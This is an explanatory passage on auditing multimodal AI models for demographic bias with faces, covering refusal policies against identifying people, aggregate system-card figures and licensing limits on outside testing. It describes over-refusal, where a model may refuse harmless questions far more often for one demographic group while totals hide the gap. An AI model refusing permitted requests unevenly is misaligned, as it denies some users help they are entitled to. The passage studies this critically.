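Some refusals are deliberate. OpenAI trained GPT-4V, its first widely available model that accepted images, to refuse to identify people in photographs. In the model's system card, the safety-test report published with it in September 2023, OpenAI reported that it refused more than 98% of the time in internal tests. OpenAI also added refusals for most requests to guess traits such as race. Anthropic has likewise told developers that its Claude models refuse to name people in images.

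A policy against naming people in photographs need not stop a model from comparing two faces. In Elobaid's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none of the face pairs. But a model that has learned to refuse identification might also refuse some comparisons, perhaps more often when it recognizes a celebrity. Many face datasets consist of celebrities, so refusal rates measured on them may not apply to ordinary people.

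### What system cards report

Recent system cards report image tests and bias tests, but the published figures are mostly totals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that measures how often the model responds safely to forbidden requests combining text and images. The description mentions no breakdown by demographic group. A refusal would normally count as safe, so refusing more often for one group would not lower the score.

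Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model performs much like its predecessors on prompts about "bias and integrity". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, from the same month, reports that the model very rarely refuses harmless prompts in this area. Neither statement gives separate results for different demographic groups or for images and text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for a model since superseded, reports image safety as a single overall change of −0.33% from the previous model.

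Totals like these can't show the kind of gap that Liao and colleagues found. If a model refused 1% of harmless questions overall, and one group appeared in 5% of them, the model could have refused up to 20% of the questions in which that group appeared. OpenAI also runs its main safety tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so users may get refusals that the tests don't count.

### Licences and commercial models

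Outside researchers can't always test commercial models themselves. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left commercial models out of their 2025 benchmark because of restrictions in the datasets' licences. They don't specify the restrictions, but testing a commercial model usually means sending photographs to the company's servers, which a licence may not allow. GRAS also needs word probabilities, which may rule out closed models.

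Practice varies, however. Elobaid sent photographs from Balanced Faces in the Wild to Gemini, and Liao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on both FairFace and generated images. Generated images avoid the licensing problem and need no one's consent. But an image generator asked for "an older Asian man" may draw a stereotype, which may then affect the tested model's answer.

### Harms without an error rate

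A model might describe women in photographs by their looks and men by their jobs. If every description is accurate, an auditor who marks each one right or wrong will find no errors, because the harm lies in the pattern across many answers. The auditor can count how often the model mentions looks, jobs or race for each group, but this will miss any pattern the auditor didn't think to count.

A model can treat all groups equally and still be harmful. If it were equally certain that everyone was dishonest, it would have no gap between groups and would score 0 on GRAS. Auditors therefore also need to report how often a model judges character from a face at all, although this count doesn't distinguish a mild remark from a racist insult.

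Someone has to read the answers to make these distinctions, and having a language model do it carries its own risks. Liao and colleagues compared their model's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing with those of human readers. The model agreed with the readers on 93% of pairs about brands but only 87.5% of pairs about people, the lowest figure for any type of topic. An auditor who relies on such a model should have people check a sample from every group, because the model's mistakes may also be more common for some groups than for others.
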